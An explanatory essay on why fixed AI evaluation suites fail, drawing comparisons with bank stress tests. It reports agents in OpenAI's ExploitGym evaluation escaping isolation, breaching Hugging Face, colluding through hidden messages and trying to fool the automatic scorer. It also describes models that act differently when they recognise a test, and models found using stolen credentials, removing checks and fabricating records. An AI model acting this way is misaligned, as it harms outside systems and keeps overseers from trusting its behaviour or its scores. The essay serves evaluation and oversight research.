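
In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which could use software tools and take many steps on their own. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolated computer environments to contain the models.

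The isolation failed. In its technical report, OpenAI says agents reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into one other outside service. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to contact one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

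OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their evidence is fairly direct, since it comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning. But the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

ExploitGym measured whether a model could exploit a particular flaw. A high score is a good reason to think that a model could attack a real company, but it does not show whether the model would do so without being asked. An agent that broke out of its environment could receive the same score as one that stayed inside.

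OpenAI built a test of that tendency only after the incident. In preliminary experiments, models compromised out-of-scope systems less than 1 percent as often as before when OpenAI used the instructions and software from Codex, its programming product. This is reassuring about Codex, but the break-in happened in a research setting without those protections.

OpenAI already knew of the danger and had listed undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy as research categories since April 2025. Similarly, the Fed knew about rising interest rates in early 2022 but left them out of the scenario that set capital requirements.

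Warnings also came from outside the test scores. Agents had been leaving messages for one another on a shared software service since May. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July they found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down. Cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors likewise did not act on surveillance reports, though they had many months to respond, compared with OpenAI's weeks.

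The comparison is weak in two places. Interest rates can only rise or fall, so a second scenario would have closed much of the gap in the Fed's test. What an agent with software tools might do has no such limit, and a developer can keep adding tests without coming close to covering everything. The Fed's test is also a calculation, which cannot by itself cause a bank to fail. An AI evaluation runs the actual model, and in this case the harm occurred during the evaluation.

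OpenAI says in its report that it has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitoring finds something worrying, such as an attempt to get around a safeguard. Such monitoring could catch a break-in that no scored test measures, if someone acts on the alert.

### When the score does not track the capability

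Even when a test suite covers a danger, its test can give the wrong result. The best-documented cases come from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. It measures programming ability rather than danger, but OpenAI considers tracking this kind of ability an important part of its framework. When OpenAI built the set in 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem.

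OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For one problem, the tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the problem did not specify.

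About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, are faulty. If a correct solution could never pass them, an honest score could not go above about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. Faults in the test may explain part of the apparent slowdown in progress.

OpenAI recommended that developers use another set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models' pass rate on this set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. But it estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had found 249. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the older set "Flawed".

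The direction of a test suite's error matters for a safety decision, because tests that reject correct answers understate what a model can do. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores at least 75 percent on a suite of hacking tasks, but 30 percent of the tasks reject correct answers. A model that can do 95 percent of the tasks will pass only 95 percent of the remaining ones, for a score of 66.5 percent, and the developer will conclude that it is below the threshold.

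Tests can also be too lenient. The engineers judged that 9.4 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. In a test of a dangerous skill, leniency makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which mostly wastes the developer's time. But in a test of good behaviour, such as whether a model obeys a restriction, it lets a model that behaves badly pass.

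A suite can also be too easy to measure the strongest models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a safety rule applied at a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's current suite could not establish whether a model had reached that threshold.

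Graders can also be a problem when they are models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's tests, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they were judging, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods allow, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

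Silicon Valley Bank's CET1 ratio was misleading, but the bond losses it left out were in the bank's published accounts, so anyone could subtract them. No published figure gives an AI model's true ability. OpenAI found the faults in the two programming test sets only through detailed audits, which used teams of engineers and, for SWE-bench Pro, an automated review.

### Leaked questions and models that notice the test

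The OpenAI audit found another fault in SWE-bench Verified. Its problems come from public software, so the answers may have been in models' training data. To test for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced one solution word for word, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID.

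OpenAI compares leaked test answers to showing students an exam before they sit it. The effect on safety depends on the test. Leaked answers to a hacking test make a model look more capable than it is, so the developer errs on the side of caution. But if the leaked answers are to a test of good behaviour, the model may learn to behave well only on those questions.

A model can also react to a test it has never seen if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason through a set of rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include lying and secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions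 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they treated the situation as a test and more often if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

A hypothetical model breaks the rules in 0.2 percent of cases that it classifies as tests and in 5 percent of all others. If it correctly classifies 90 percent of tests, its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.7 percent. If it also misclassifies 10 percent of real situations as tests, its rate in real use is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 5, or about 4.5 percent. The developer would underestimate the real rate by a factor of more than six.

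But models do not always look better when they recognize a test. In a study from November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases, compared with 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

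The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered. When its reasoning identified the purpose correctly, it respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent when it thought it was being tested on whether it could resist malicious instructions hidden in its material. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result makes evaluation awareness harder to correct for, because a developer cannot assume that it inflates every score.

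A developer also cannot rely on a model to mention that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, simple statistical classifiers that read the internal activity of six openly available models. For every model, the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models carry information about the difference, but not that they always act on it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar finding by Anthropic that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so.

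The problem seems to be growing. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the OpenAI study found that the direction can be surprising.

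Banks have no real equivalent of an AI model that behaves differently when it is being tested. The Fed calculates losses from a bank's balance sheet, which does not change because a scenario is hypothetical. The closest parallel is window dressing, in which a bank shrinks its balance sheet just before a reporting date. A bank can, however, build a portfolio to suit a scenario it expects, as some did with the macro hedges that Michael Barr described. A developer does something similar, intentionally or not, when it trains a model on tasks much like those in a well-known test.

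### What could replace or supplement a fixed suite

Finding some of these problems requires testers who do not follow a fixed list. Under the EU code, developers should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. Several of these actions resemble what happened in July.

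This kind of search resembles a reverse stress test, but auditors don't have decades of data for judging how plausible a failure is. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on OpenAI's methods, notes that the auditors' results depend on their access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. Finding a serious failure is therefore strong evidence, but auditors may find nothing only because they ran out of time.

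New and secret tests deal well with leaked questions. OpenAI has called for more tests that experts write privately, and cites its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy does much less to prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may notice inconsistencies even in a simulation based on real conversations, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The Fed had a similar problem, since banks could still guess that the next scenario would be a recession even though the Fed hid the details.

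A safety case is an argument made by the developer, rather than a set of scores. The developer must list the ways a model could cause severe harm and show evidence that each one is sufficiently unlikely. For ExploitGym, OpenAI would have had to argue that agents could not get out of their environment. A reviewer could then have asked about the shared software service, which agents had been misusing since May. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out protections for each stage, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release. This is roughly the material a safety case would need.

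The method still relies on people anticipating the right failures and on the underlying tests. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. A persuasive document can also hide an untested assumption, as Silicon Valley Bank's emergency funding plan did.

Incident reports can reveal dangers that the tests omitted. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the code must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines help only if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI, for example, detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

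METR wants independent investigators to look into the causes as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access they would need, including the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. American banking law already requires a similar review by the inspector general after a costly bank failure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI invited the investigators and could redact non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

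The main objection to changing the tests is that it makes results hard to compare. If one model scores 60 percent on last year's suite and its successor scores 58 percent on this year's, nobody can tell whether the new model is weaker or the new test is harder. Banks made a similar complaint when their capital requirements changed with each year's scenario. Fixed tests are also good at catching regressions, where a new version loses a protection the old one had, which is partly why OpenAI keeps them.

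Developers can reduce the problem by running the older model on the new suite too. If it scores 45 percent and its successor scores 58, the successor has improved by 13 points on the same tasks. This costs more, requires the older model to remain available, and works only if both models react to the test in the same way. If the newer model recognises the test more often, that may account for part of the 13 points.
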